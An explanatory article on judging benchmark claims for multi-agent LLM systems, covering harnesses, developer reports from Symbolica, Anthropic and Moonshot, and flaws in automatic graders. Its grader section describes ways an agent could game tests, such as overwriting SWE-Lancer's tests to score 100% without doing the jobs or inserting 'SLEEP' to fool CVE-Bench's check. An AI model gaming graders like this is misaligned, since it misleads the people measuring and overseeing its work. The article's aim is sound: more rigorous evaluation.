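# Evaluating benchmark claims for multi-agent LLM systems that use subagents and code execution

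## How multi-agent systems work and what a benchmark score claims

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. A multi-agent LLM system runs several models, or several copies of the same model, on one task, and at least one of them works from another's output. AI companies now sell these systems for research and programming. Many of the systems can also run code, and their makers often promote them with benchmark scores, usually the percentage of tasks a system solves on a standard test. If a new system scores 60% and a simpler one, called the *baseline*, scored 45%, the two percentages leave out most of what a reader needs to judge whether teamwork or code made the difference.

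### The parts

By itself, a model answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls, and it can request a web search or a file but needs other software to carry out the request. An *agent* is a model that such software runs in a loop. The software sends text to the model, the model replies with a tool request, and the software runs the tool and appends the result to the text. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools or a limit ends the run.

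A model's *context* is the text it can read when it produces its next output. Every model has a maximum context length, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the limit for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as 272,000 tokens. The paper also shows that GPT-5's answers get worse as the input grows, even well below that limit. Engineers call this effect context rot.

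The *harness* is the software around the model, including prompts, tools, memory, the agent loop and any helpers. People use the term differently, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with a complaint from someone who could not reconcile the many explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" they had heard at a machine learning conference. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the execution loop. Others use "harness" for everything that isn't the model, which is more useful for interpreting test results. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, defines this broad sense precisely as three procedures. One selects what the model sees, another carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the work, and the third ends the run. An agent is then the pair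 (m, h) of a model m and a harness h.

*Code execution* is a tool that runs programs the model writes and shows it the output. In the simplest form, each program starts without any variables from earlier ones. A *REPL* (read-eval-print loop) is a session that keeps its variables, so a table that an agent loads at step one is still available at step nine. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a REPL as a cycle in which the user or a model enters a statement, the session evaluates it and updates the program's state, the output appears, and the next statement builds on that state.

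A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task, with its own context. The *orchestrator* divides the work, starts the subagents and combines what they return. It is usually the lead agent but sometimes an ordinary program. Some designs pass very little text between the orchestrator and its subagents. In the developer kit described in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally starts with its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and perhaps a project file. It does not receive the lead's conversation unless it is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far. The lead can pass it one string of text and receives only its final message. Other designs allow more communication. The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for example, can message one another and leave files in a shared folder, though each still has a separate context.

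### One task, start to finish

In an invented task, a folder holds a ferry operator's log of 9,000 sailings in 2019 and 300 pages of its annual reports. The task is to find which line cancelled the largest share of its sailings and by how many percentage points that share differs from the published figure, if cancellations are counted the same way in the log and the reports.

The lead agent lists the folder and starts two subagents. It asks one to use the log to work out the share of sailings cancelled on each line. It asks the other to find the published shares in the reports, along with any statement of how the operator counts cancellations.

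The log subagent uses a REPL to write a short program that loads the log as a table and counts cancellations by line. The first output looks wrong because one line shows no cancellations. The subagent checks the rows and finds that clerks on that line typed "canc." where the others typed "cancelled". It corrects the program, runs it again and returns one sentence reporting that the North Line has the highest cancellation rate, with 62 of 1,000 sailings cancelled, or 6.2%. Meanwhile, the reading subagent has gone through the reports. It returns the published figure for the North Line, 4.9%, and adds from a footnote that the operator leaves out cancellations caused by weather.

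Neither subagent has seen the other's material, but the lead has both messages in its context. They don't match, so the lead asks the log subagent for the same count without weather. The table is still in the session, so this takes only one more line of code. The North Line still ranks first, now with 47 of 1,000, or 4.7%. The lead subtracts and submits "North Line, 0.2 percentage points".

### Where gains and losses come from

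Designers have several reasons to expect such a system to outperform a single agent. Running independent subtasks in parallel saves time, because the whole set takes only as long as the slowest one. Delegation also keeps contexts short. In the ferry task, the lead's context never contained the 300 pages of reports or the log subagent's false start. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, gives this as the main benefit, because test logs, exploration notes and other by-products stay out of the main conversation, where they would bury the user's requirements. Code execution also provides a check on the work. A model would probably make a mistake if it tallied 9,000 rows by reading them, whereas a program counts exactly, and an implausible zero in its output exposes a bug.

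Code can also call subagents. Suppose the ferry log gave the reason for each cancellation as a free-text remark. No simple program can sort "swell too high at the pier" from "pier crew absent", but a program can loop over the remarks, pass each to a fresh model call and tally the replies. The "recursive language model" that Zhang and colleagues propose is built around this method. The harness stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a REPL and shows the lead model only some facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model then writes code that cuts the prompt into pieces and calls a model on as many of them as the task needs. At a recursion depth of one, each helper is a plain model call. At greater depths, a helper can have its own REPL and helpers. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) hypothesize in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that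 this should help because a good harness turns a long, unfamiliar task into many short inputs of a kind that the model already handles well.

The losses come largely from the same separation. If the reading subagent had left the footnote out of its summary, the lead would have submitted 1.3 points instead of 0.2, with nothing in its context to show that anything was missing. The lead can cause the same error by failing to ask how the operator counts. Models are not especially good at working out what each subagent needs to be told. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on this task in 110 scenarios. The models either assigned pieces of information to roles or wrote the prompts, with irrelevant material mixed in. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%.

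Vague delegation also produces duplicated work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Multi-agent systems are also more expensive to run. The article reports that they use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent.

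Some work doesn't divide well among agents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises against delegating small tasks, edits to the same file, and chains in which each step needs the full output of the one before. The ferry task had a similar dependency, since the right count depended on a footnote in the other subagent's material, and this added a round of messages. One agent with a REPL might well have done the whole job, which is why the choice of baseline matters so much.

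### From runs to a score

A benchmark consists of tasks, an environment where the system works on them, a grader, and a rule for combining the results into one score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and recommends a clean environment for every trial, because files left over from an earlier one can help or hinder the next. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a stored one, a language model with a list of criteria, or a person. It may also check the effects of the agent's actions instead of its written answer. For a flight-booking task, the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of the agent's closing message.

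A benchmark score can change considerably with the number of attempts and how they are counted. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, and pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A report could therefore correctly give this agent's score on the task as 42%, 75% or 98%, depending on the measure.

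Most headline scores are averages over tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats such an average as an estimate of a system's average performance over all the tasks that might have come from the same source. The paper is about predictive models, but its reasoning also applies to agents. The estimate is sound if the system is independent of the test data, the test items are independent draws from one fixed source, and there are enough of them.

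To keep a test independent, evaluators use a *held-out set*, a group of tasks that a system's builders cannot use during development. The practice goes back to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA, after years of grand promises from AI researchers, began to judge projects on data that the contestants had not seen. Benchmark designers today often publish some tasks for development and keep others private. Public tasks can influence an agent system through its harness as well as through the model's training. If engineers read the failures on a public set and then rewrite the lead agent's prompt, they have fitted the harness to those tasks, even if the model never changed.

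A success rate is also a poor measure of how well agents work together. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, points out that researchers designed most of the popular benchmarks for single agents. The score doesn't record the tokens a team used, the turns that repeated one another, or what happened when one agent got stuck.

### From a score to a claim

An agent consists of a model and a harness, so its benchmark score depends on both. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends reading every benchmark result as the outcome of such a pairing. People tend to make narrower claims from results, such as that subagents or code execution raised the score. But two harnesses seldom differ in only one respect, and the one with subagents may also have better prompts, more retries and a larger budget. According to *How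 Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a useful test of a component has to state what changes in the support the model gets, which outcome the change affects, and what resources it consumes.

What a comparison shows also depends on the question it was meant to answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests of the best a system can do, with whatever harness and budget a capable user would choose, from controlled comparisons, which keep tasks, scoring and budget fixed. Both are legitimate, but a win in the first kind of test shows that one whole package did better than another, not which part was responsible.

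Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from psychological testing for drawing a larger conclusion from a score. The evaluator states the conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For the claim that subagents or code execution improved a system, each condition depends on the one before it.

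1. The grader was right. It passed the runs that solved the task and failed the others (outcome validity), and the tasks could be solved only with the ability under test (task validity).
2. The score did not come from leaked answers or a flaw in the grading. An agent that finds the ferry answer in a file the test's designers forgot to delete gets the same mark as one that counts the sailings.
3. The difference exceeds chance. Models vary from run to run, so even one system tested twice will usually get two different scores.
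4. Extra computation does not explain the difference. A team normally uses more tokens than a lone agent, so the baseline needs the same allowance (budget matching) before the division of labour can take the credit.
5. The gain comes from the named component. The direct test is an ablation, a rerun with that component removed or replaced and everything else left alone.
6. Other people can reproduce the result from the same code, model and settings.
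7. The gain carries over to new tasks, including tasks unlike the ones the developers had in view while tuning the system.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) quotes the testing theorist Michael Kane, who wrote that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and adds that the links must also connect. Evidence for one step and evidence for the next often come from separate studies. They can be combined only if they concern the same system, tasks, conditions, outcome and period, or if someone has shown that the differences don't matter. For example, a developer might publish a high score for a new model with twenty subagents and support it with an ablation of last year's model with three. Both results could be sound, but the ablation would not show how much the twenty subagents contributed to the new score.

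## Developers' reports of their own results

The first public evidence for a multi-agent system is usually an announcement by the company that built it. Such an announcement is comparable to a medical case report, in which a doctor describes one patient's treatment and outcome. A case report can show that something is possible, and a careful one gives other doctors enough detail to test the treatment properly. But it has no control group, and doctors are more likely to write up a striking recovery than a drug that did nothing. Developers likewise choose the benchmark, the baseline and which results to publish. Their numbers may all be correct, but the settings and footnotes are often more informative than the headline gain.

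### Agentica on ARC-AGI-2

Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) is a good example because it is short and specific ("SotA" means state of the art). Symbolica develops Agentica, an open-source framework for agents that work in a persistent REPL. On 10 February 2026, Symbolica reported that a 350-line Agentica agent had raised the scores of three leading models on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark from 2025, and released the agent's code.

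Each ARC-AGI-2 task is a puzzle with a few pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to one or more test inputs. It can submit two candidate outputs for each test input and gets credit if either is right, so the score is a form of pass@2. When a task has several test inputs, each counts for an equal fraction of the task's score. The public evaluation set has 120 tasks.

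The baselines are the same models using chain of thought, meaning they reason in text before answering. With Agentica, the model also writes programs. Its REPL starts with the task's example pairs and test inputs as variables, along with a function that measures how closely a predicted grid matches the correct one. The agent guesses a rule, writes it as a Python function, runs it on the example pairs and uses any mismatches to revise the guess. To finish, it must return the code of a function that solves the task, with an explanation of how it works.

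The REPL also contains a function that starts another agent. The lead agent can use it to pursue two hypotheses at once or to have a subagent study a single example pair. The lead agent passes only the variables that the subagent needs. Symbolica took this idea from the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues. The model decides on each task whether to delegate, because the harness has no fixed plan for delegation. Symbolica allowed up to nine subagents per attempt and ran two attempts per task.

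| Model | Baseline score | Score with Agentica | Gain (points) | Baseline cost per task | Cost per task with Agentica | Average agents per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 6.25 | $3.81 | $6.94 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% (107 tasks) | 70.27% | 10.46 | $2.05 | $5.03 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 21.43 | $1.37 | $10.40 | 1.4 |

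### What the numbers imply about subagents

Opus 4.5 had the largest gain of the three models, but teams of up to ten agents are unlikely to explain it. The last column of the table shows that it averaged 1.4 agents per attempt, including the lead, or 0.4 subagents. Since any attempt that delegated must have started at least one subagent, at most about four in ten attempts can have used one. In the rest, a single agent worked in a REPL.

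Some of that gain reflects a low starting point, since a model that scores 28% has more failures left to fix. A fairer comparison is the share of the missing credit that each model recovered with Agentica, which was 30% for Opus 4.5, 30% for Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.2. If the figure of 2.6 agents for Opus 4.6 also includes the lead agent, that model used about four times as many subagents as Opus 4.5 and recovered the same share. The models differ in too many other ways to draw a firm conclusion, but these results give no sign that more delegation led to more correct answers.

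The evidence for GPT-5.2 is better. Symbolica cites a rival harness by Chakravorty and colleagues that also gives the model a Python REPL but has no option for recursive spawning. It scored 68.33%, which Symbolica calls comparable to its own 70.27%. The difference is a little over two tasks out of 120. The rival harness gained 8.5 points over the 59.81% baseline, compared with 10.5 for Symbolica's Agentica. The two harnesses presumably differ in other ways too, but this is the closest thing to a test of subagents in the announcement, and it suggests that most of the gain came from running code and seeing the results.

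The GPT-5.2 baseline score of 59.81% covers only 107 of the 120 tasks. Symbolica notes that the score falls to 53.33% on all 120. Both percentages correspond to 64 solved tasks, so the lower figure seems to count the 13 missing tasks as failures. Agentica's gain is 10 points over the higher baseline and 17 over the lower one, but neither is a like-for-like comparison.

The right comparison would use the same 107 tasks for both systems. Symbolica doesn't give Agentica's score on those tasks, but Agentica earned credit for about 84.3 of the full 120. It would have scored 66.7% on the shared tasks if it solved all 13 that the baseline lacks, and 78.8% if it solved none of them. Agentica therefore beat the baseline by somewhere between 7 and 19 points on the shared tasks.

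### What else changed between the runs

Agentica also cost more per task than the baseline, by a factor of 1.8 for Opus 4.6, 2.5 for GPT-5.2 and 7.6 for Opus 4.5. The gains in points increased in the same order, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. With the same budget, the baseline might have closed part of the gap, for example by sampling many answers and submitting the two most common.

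Some of the dollar figures are estimates. AI companies charge less for input that their servers have recently processed and stored in a cache. For both Opus models, Symbolica assumed that 85% of input tokens would qualify for this discount. Caching was off during the Opus 4.5 run, so $10.40 is what a task might have cost with caching. At list prices, the run itself would have cost more.

The baseline and Agentica runs of Opus 4.5 may also have had different reasoning limits. The baseline is labeled "32k", which probably means that the model could use up to 32,000 tokens to think. For the Agentica run, Symbolica chose the "high" setting on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI companies. OpenRouter converts that setting into a token limit, which can be as high as 128,000 depending on another setting that Symbolica left blank. Symbolica doesn't report the resulting limit. Part of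 the largest gain in the table could therefore come from longer thinking on each call rather than from subagents or code.

### The missing runs

The most useful addition would be a run with the REPL but without subagents. This looks easy, because an Agentica agent can delegate only if the harness puts the spawning function in its REPL. At Symbolica's reported prices, running all 120 tasks with GPT-5.2 costs about $600, and Anthropic and OpenAI had donated credits for the project. A baseline with the same budget as Agentica would also have been affordable, and would show how much of the gain a user could buy without the new harness.

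Symbolica reports one score for each model and no repeated runs, so there is no direct measure of how much the scores vary by chance. The harness could retry an attempt three times after a software error with Opus 4.6, but only once with the other two models. These retries don't give a model extra guesses at the puzzle, so the difference probably matters little for the comparison with the baselines, but it makes comparisons between the three models slightly less reliable.

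Symbolica did not test Agentica on held-out tasks either. If a model saw the public answers in training, both its baseline and its Agentica score could be too high, and the effect on the gain is hard to predict. Any tuning of the harness on these tasks would raise only the Agentica score. ARC-AGI-2 also has a semi-private set for official testing. Johan Land's system scored 72.9% on that set, at $38.99 per task. Symbolica compares its own 70.27% with that score, but the two systems worked on different puzzles.

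Symbolica suggests that its strategy should in theory work for any complex reasoning task, since the harness contains no method specific to ARC puzzles. That may be right, but these puzzles suit the design unusually well. Their example pairs let an agent check a proposed rule immediately and with almost no effort, whereas many research questions have no such check.

### Anthropic's research system

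Anthropic made a larger claim in June 2025 but gave less detail about the test. Its research system used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, for the subagents. On an internal test, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. In Anthropic's example, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the companies among subagents and got the right answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

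The software developer Simon Willison had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the complexity. In *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about Anthropic's article, he credited its detailed account of the engineering with removing those doubts. The article gives less detail about how the 90.2% was measured. It does not report either system's score. The figure is presumably a relative improvement, so it could represent a rise from 30% to 57% or from 50% to 95%. The article also does not give the number of tasks in the test. It describes starting development with about 20 queries and using a language model as the judge, but does not say whether the 90.2% came from the same setup.

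Anthropic also analysed scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the figure to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem.

The correlation between tokens and scores in Anthropic's BrowseComp analysis could count against the claim that dividing work among agents improved the results. Anthropic reports that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent on average, and it doesn't mention matching the budgets in its internal test. It argues that a single agent can't use that many tokens well because its context fills up, whereas each subagent starts with an empty one. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't show how well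 a single agent would do with four times the tokens and some way to clear its context. The value of a token also depends on the model. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

Unequal tuning is another possible explanation. Anthropic describes prompts as its main means of improving the agents' behaviour. The prompts include rules for how much effort to use, from one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research. In a separate experiment, an agent rewrote the description of a faulty tool, and later agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. If small changes in wording can have effects that large, a fair comparison requires tuning the single agent as carefully as the multi-agent system, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

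Anthropic limited its claim to certain kinds of work. It recommended multi-agent systems for research that splits into independent directions, and warned that most coding tasks have less work that can be done in parallel.

### Moonshot's Agent Swarm

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes the kind of single-agent baseline that Anthropic's article lacks. It presents a model that can start subagents and run them in parallel, a mode that Moonshot calls Agent Swarm. Moonshot trained the model specifically for this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and updated the orchestrator while keeping the subagents fixed.

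Moonshot's reward design shows that models don't automatically learn to delegate usefully. An orchestrator can end up doing all the work itself, so Moonshot added a bonus for starting subagents. That bonus encourages starting them unnecessarily, so Moonshot added another for subtasks that the subagents finished. It phased out both bonuses during training, leaving only the reward for doing the task well. A different model in the same harness might therefore gain much less from subagents.

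Kimi Team tested the swarm on three benchmarks, including WideSearch and Moonshot's internal Swarm Bench. WideSearch tasks require collecting large sets of facts and are scored by item-level F1, which combines the accuracy of the collected items with the share of the wanted items found.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent that clears its context | Agent Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
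| WideSearch | 72.7 | not given | 79.0 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | not given | 58.3 |

Kimi Team reports that its agent swarm scored 78.4 on BrowseComp, 17.8 points above the 60.6 scored by a single agent. But the single agent had no way to free up space in its context, and the team counted any task that exceeded the limit of 256,000 tokens as a failure. In another condition, the harness discarded the single agent's history whenever it passed a set length, and the agent carried on. This crude method raised its score to 74.9, which achieved about four fifths of the reported gain without subagents and reduced the swarm's advantage to 3.5 points.

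Kimi Team deserves credit for publishing the stronger baseline in the main results and in a chart alongside the swarm. In the text, however, it presents the 17.8-point difference as the benefit of multi-agent orchestration. The 3.5-point difference that remains against the stronger baseline is based on a single run of each system. The two modes also used different system prompts, so even this smaller difference doesn't isolate the effect of the subagents.

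The WideSearch scores are steadier because they are averages over four runs. But the single agent in that test had no context clearing, so it's unclear how much of the 6.3-point gain would remain against a better baseline. The 16.7-point gain on Swarm Bench is the hardest to generalize from because Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

None of these comparisons matches total computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so a swarm with ten subagents could take more than a thousand steps. Kimi Team instead measures "critical steps", which count only the longest branch whenever subagents run in parallel:

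critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents and each subagent takes 40 steps, the system takes 401 steps in all, but only 41 critical steps. Critical steps are a sensible measure of how long a user has to wait but a poor measure of cost, because in this example the count leaves out the steps of nine of the ten subagents. Kimi Team reports that the swarm beat the context-clearing agent on BrowseComp with far fewer critical steps, but it gives no token count or price for the swarm.

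The evidence for speed is better. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with the largest advantage at the highest target score. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a later product page, describes the system as approximately 4.5 times faster than single-agent execution, whereas the original report gave "up to" 4.5 times for one benchmark. The page also advertises up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task, and notes that the swarm now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3.

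Moonshot AI has also published demonstrations in *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. In one, 100 subagents search for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. In another, the swarm collects more than 200 essays by the investor Paul Graham from scattered sources. These examples show what people might do with a swarm, but they include no success rate or comparison with a single agent.

The next version, Kimi K2.6, scored 7.9 points higher than K2.5 on BrowseComp when both ran as swarms. This comparison isolates the change of model, since the software vendor Verdent notes that the architecture stayed the same while the model received more training. Verdent nevertheless described the result as the only public benchmark result that isolates the swarm architecture. Measuring what the swarm adds to K2.6 would require K2.6's score as a single agent with good context management.

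### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Developers sometimes report gains from removing subagents too. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised business customers to consider merging many of their subagents into the main agent. In the company's comparisons across several customers' systems, a single agent with "skills", which are packages of instructions it loads when needed, often gave better results than either a team of subagents or a single agent with one enormous prompt. In many cases it was also cheaper and faster.

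According to Anthropic, many of the weaker designs arose because each department built its own subagent, so the system copied the organization chart. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer-facing assistant, which made replies slow and their tone inconsistent. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German article about Anthropic's advice, lists other problems the company found, such as details lost at each handover and teams that tested only their own part, so that nobody measured the final result. It also mentions a customer that measured roughly double the speed after the change.

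As evidence about subagents in general, this has much the same weaknesses as the announcements in their favour. The customers are anonymous, and the word "often" appears in place of scores. The redesigns changed the instructions and tools as well as the number of agents, so it is unclear which change helped. The losing designs may also have been weak baselines, as Moonshot's single agent was before it could clear its context. A well-planned team of agents might have done better than one copied from the organization chart.

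The advice is compatible with Anthropic's 2025 result because answering customers and searching the web in many directions are different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel tasks, for checking work, and for cases in which a long context measurably harms a single agent's performance. It adds that much of the structure in customers' designs helped older models but is unnecessary for newer ones. A gain from subagents can therefore be real when a developer reports it and disappear with the next model. Anthropic released the article with a migration kit that developers can use to compare the alternatives on their own agents.

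## Test suites and automatic graders

A benchmark score counts the tasks that a grader marks as passed, so a fault in the grader affects every developer's reported results on that benchmark. Most graders for agent tasks are ordinary programs. They are fast, consistent and cheap to run, but they check only what their designers thought to include.

### How graders decide

A *unit test* runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can miss errors that its inputs don't trigger. An *end-to-end test* runs the whole program as a user would, for example by logging in, placing an order and checking the receipt. It covers more code but can be flaky, meaning that the same program may pass one run and fail the next for a reason such as a slow page load.

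A *fuzz test* generates many random inputs and compares the submitted program's output with that of a reference program. The inputs need to include cases where an incorrect program would give a different output. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of relu, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If all the random inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

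A state check, such as looking for the reservation after a flight-booking task, compares the final database or file system with the one a correct run would leave behind. It fails correct work if several final states are acceptable and the designer listed only one. It also passes bad work if an agent reaches the expected state by accident, or books the right flight but cancels someone else's, and the cancellation is recorded in a table the grader doesn't check.

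String matching compares the text of a reply with a stored answer, which in the ferry task might be "North Line, 0.2 percentage points". A grader that requires the whole string would reject "0.2 points, on the North Line". If the question asked only for the name of the line, a grader that searches for the stored words anywhere in the reply would accept "not the North Line", or a list of every line the operator runs.

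To grade reports and other free text, benchmark designers often use a *model judge*, a language model that checks the answer against a reference answer or a list of criteria. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but its accuracy varies by subject. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask designers to measure how often the judge is right, how often it gives the same verdict when run again, and how often it agrees with people. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, they found that the judge accepted an empty reply as correct on questions that have no answer, where the reference is "N/A".

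Judges can do much better when they operate the software themselves. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) uses 200 web applications, each with a known bug and a known fix, and has a model check the application in a browser. Across three versions of this judge, the test for the bug passed at most 0.8% of the buggy applications and passed 99.8% of the repaired ones. But those are the easiest cases to tell apart. The figures don't show how well the judge handles partial repairs, such as when an agent removes the bug from one page but leaves it on another.

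A model judge is more likely to be biased when it compares a team with a single agent. Ten subagents will usually compile a longer report than one agent, so a judge that treats length as a sign of thoroughness would favour the team.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published their Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025, after reviewing 17 widely used agent benchmarks. It is based on two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, which must both hold for a score to measure the ability under test. Task validity fails if a shortcut lets an agent succeed without that ability, or if a task is impossible even for an agent that has it. Outcome validity fails if the grader passes bad work or rejects good work.

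The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity, and reporting. Under task validity, designers should specify software versions, clear all data between runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment at release. They should also provide a solver that completes every task, to prove that the tasks are possible. Under outcome validity, there are separate checks for each kind of grader. Under reporting, designers should release their data and code openly, estimate the effect of any remaining flaw, and report a measure of statistical uncertainty and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

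Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in their reporting.

In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. The trivial agent, which returns nothing, therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. This flaw is a particular concern for complicated systems because they have more ways to fail unnoticed. If a subagent crashes and the orchestrator gives up, the run gets full credit on these tasks.

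KernelBench tasks require models to write fast versions of kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The benchmark's fuzz test varied the numbers in each input but never its dimensions or memory layout. Kernels that worked for only one layout could pass, and the benchmark overestimated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that uses freelance programming jobs, the agent could write to the folder that held the tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password. It could therefore have replaced each test with one that always passes and scored 100% without doing any of the jobs. Finding out whether agents actually do such things requires checking run logs.

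Some errors lowered scores. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites, and 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks had broken because the sites had changed. This reduced one leading open-source agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. In one kind of attack, the agent sends a SLEEP command to a database and infers secret information from the delay. The grader only searched the database log for the word, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it. Correcting such faults reduced the overestimate by 33 points, and this one check can explain nearly all of that reduction.

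These findings describe the benchmarks in 2025, and the later record is mixed. *Veritas* (2026) audited benchmark graders, including those of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by running deliberately faulty solutions through them. In 24 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, although the full grader also checks for expected actions. In another 33, the grader rejects the idle agent but accepts a nearly correct solution. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now treat repairs as routine, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes the audit that led to Terminal-Bench 2.1. In version 4.0, *Veritas* still found 6 of 66 tasks whose graders accept a corrupted output.

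### Wrong programs that pass

A small invented example shows how a wrong program can pass a reasonable-looking test. The task is to write a function that takes the planned and actual departure times of some ferries, in minutes past the hour, and returns the average delay. It should skip any sailing for which either time is missing. An agent submits this:

```python
def mean_delay(planned, actual):
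    p = [t for t in planned if t is not None]
    a = [t for t in actual if t is not None]
    delays = [y - x for x, y in zip(p, a)]
    return sum(delays) / len(delays)
```

The test uses planned times of 10, 20 and missing, and actual times of 12, 24 and missing. The function drops the missing values and returns an average delay of 3, which is correct. But it cleans the two lists separately, so it works only when both lists have missing values in the same positions. With planned times of 10, 20 and 30 and actual times of 12, missing and 36, the delays are 2 and 6, and the average should be 4. The function pairs the second planned time with the third actual time and returns 9.

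Almost the same thing happened on SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark. Its tasks are issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), and the grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. One issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the test covered only cases where both inputs had missing data. A patch from an IBM agent passed, although it stopped with an error when only one input had missing data.

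The developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, but a benchmark needs tests that separate every correct patch from every incorrect one. Three research groups have tried to measure the difference by regrading old patches, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human reviewers had screened.

For UTBoost, Yu and colleagues used a language model to write additional tests, and two of the researchers reviewed cases where a patch and the developers' fix gave different results. They also corrected the test-log parser, which often recorded other text as test names. They found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passed, 169 of them on SWE-bench Verified. The corrections changed the positions of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

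SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the patches that had passed, and 7.8% failed. They then had a model write tests to find any difference in behaviour between a patch and the developers' fix, and found one for 29.6% of passing patches. A difference may be acceptable, since an issue often leaves details open, but in a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently, 28.6% were certainly wrong. Combining both problems, they estimated that the scores of three leading tools were 6.2 points too high.

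Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the largest estimate in *SWE-ABS*. They had a model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

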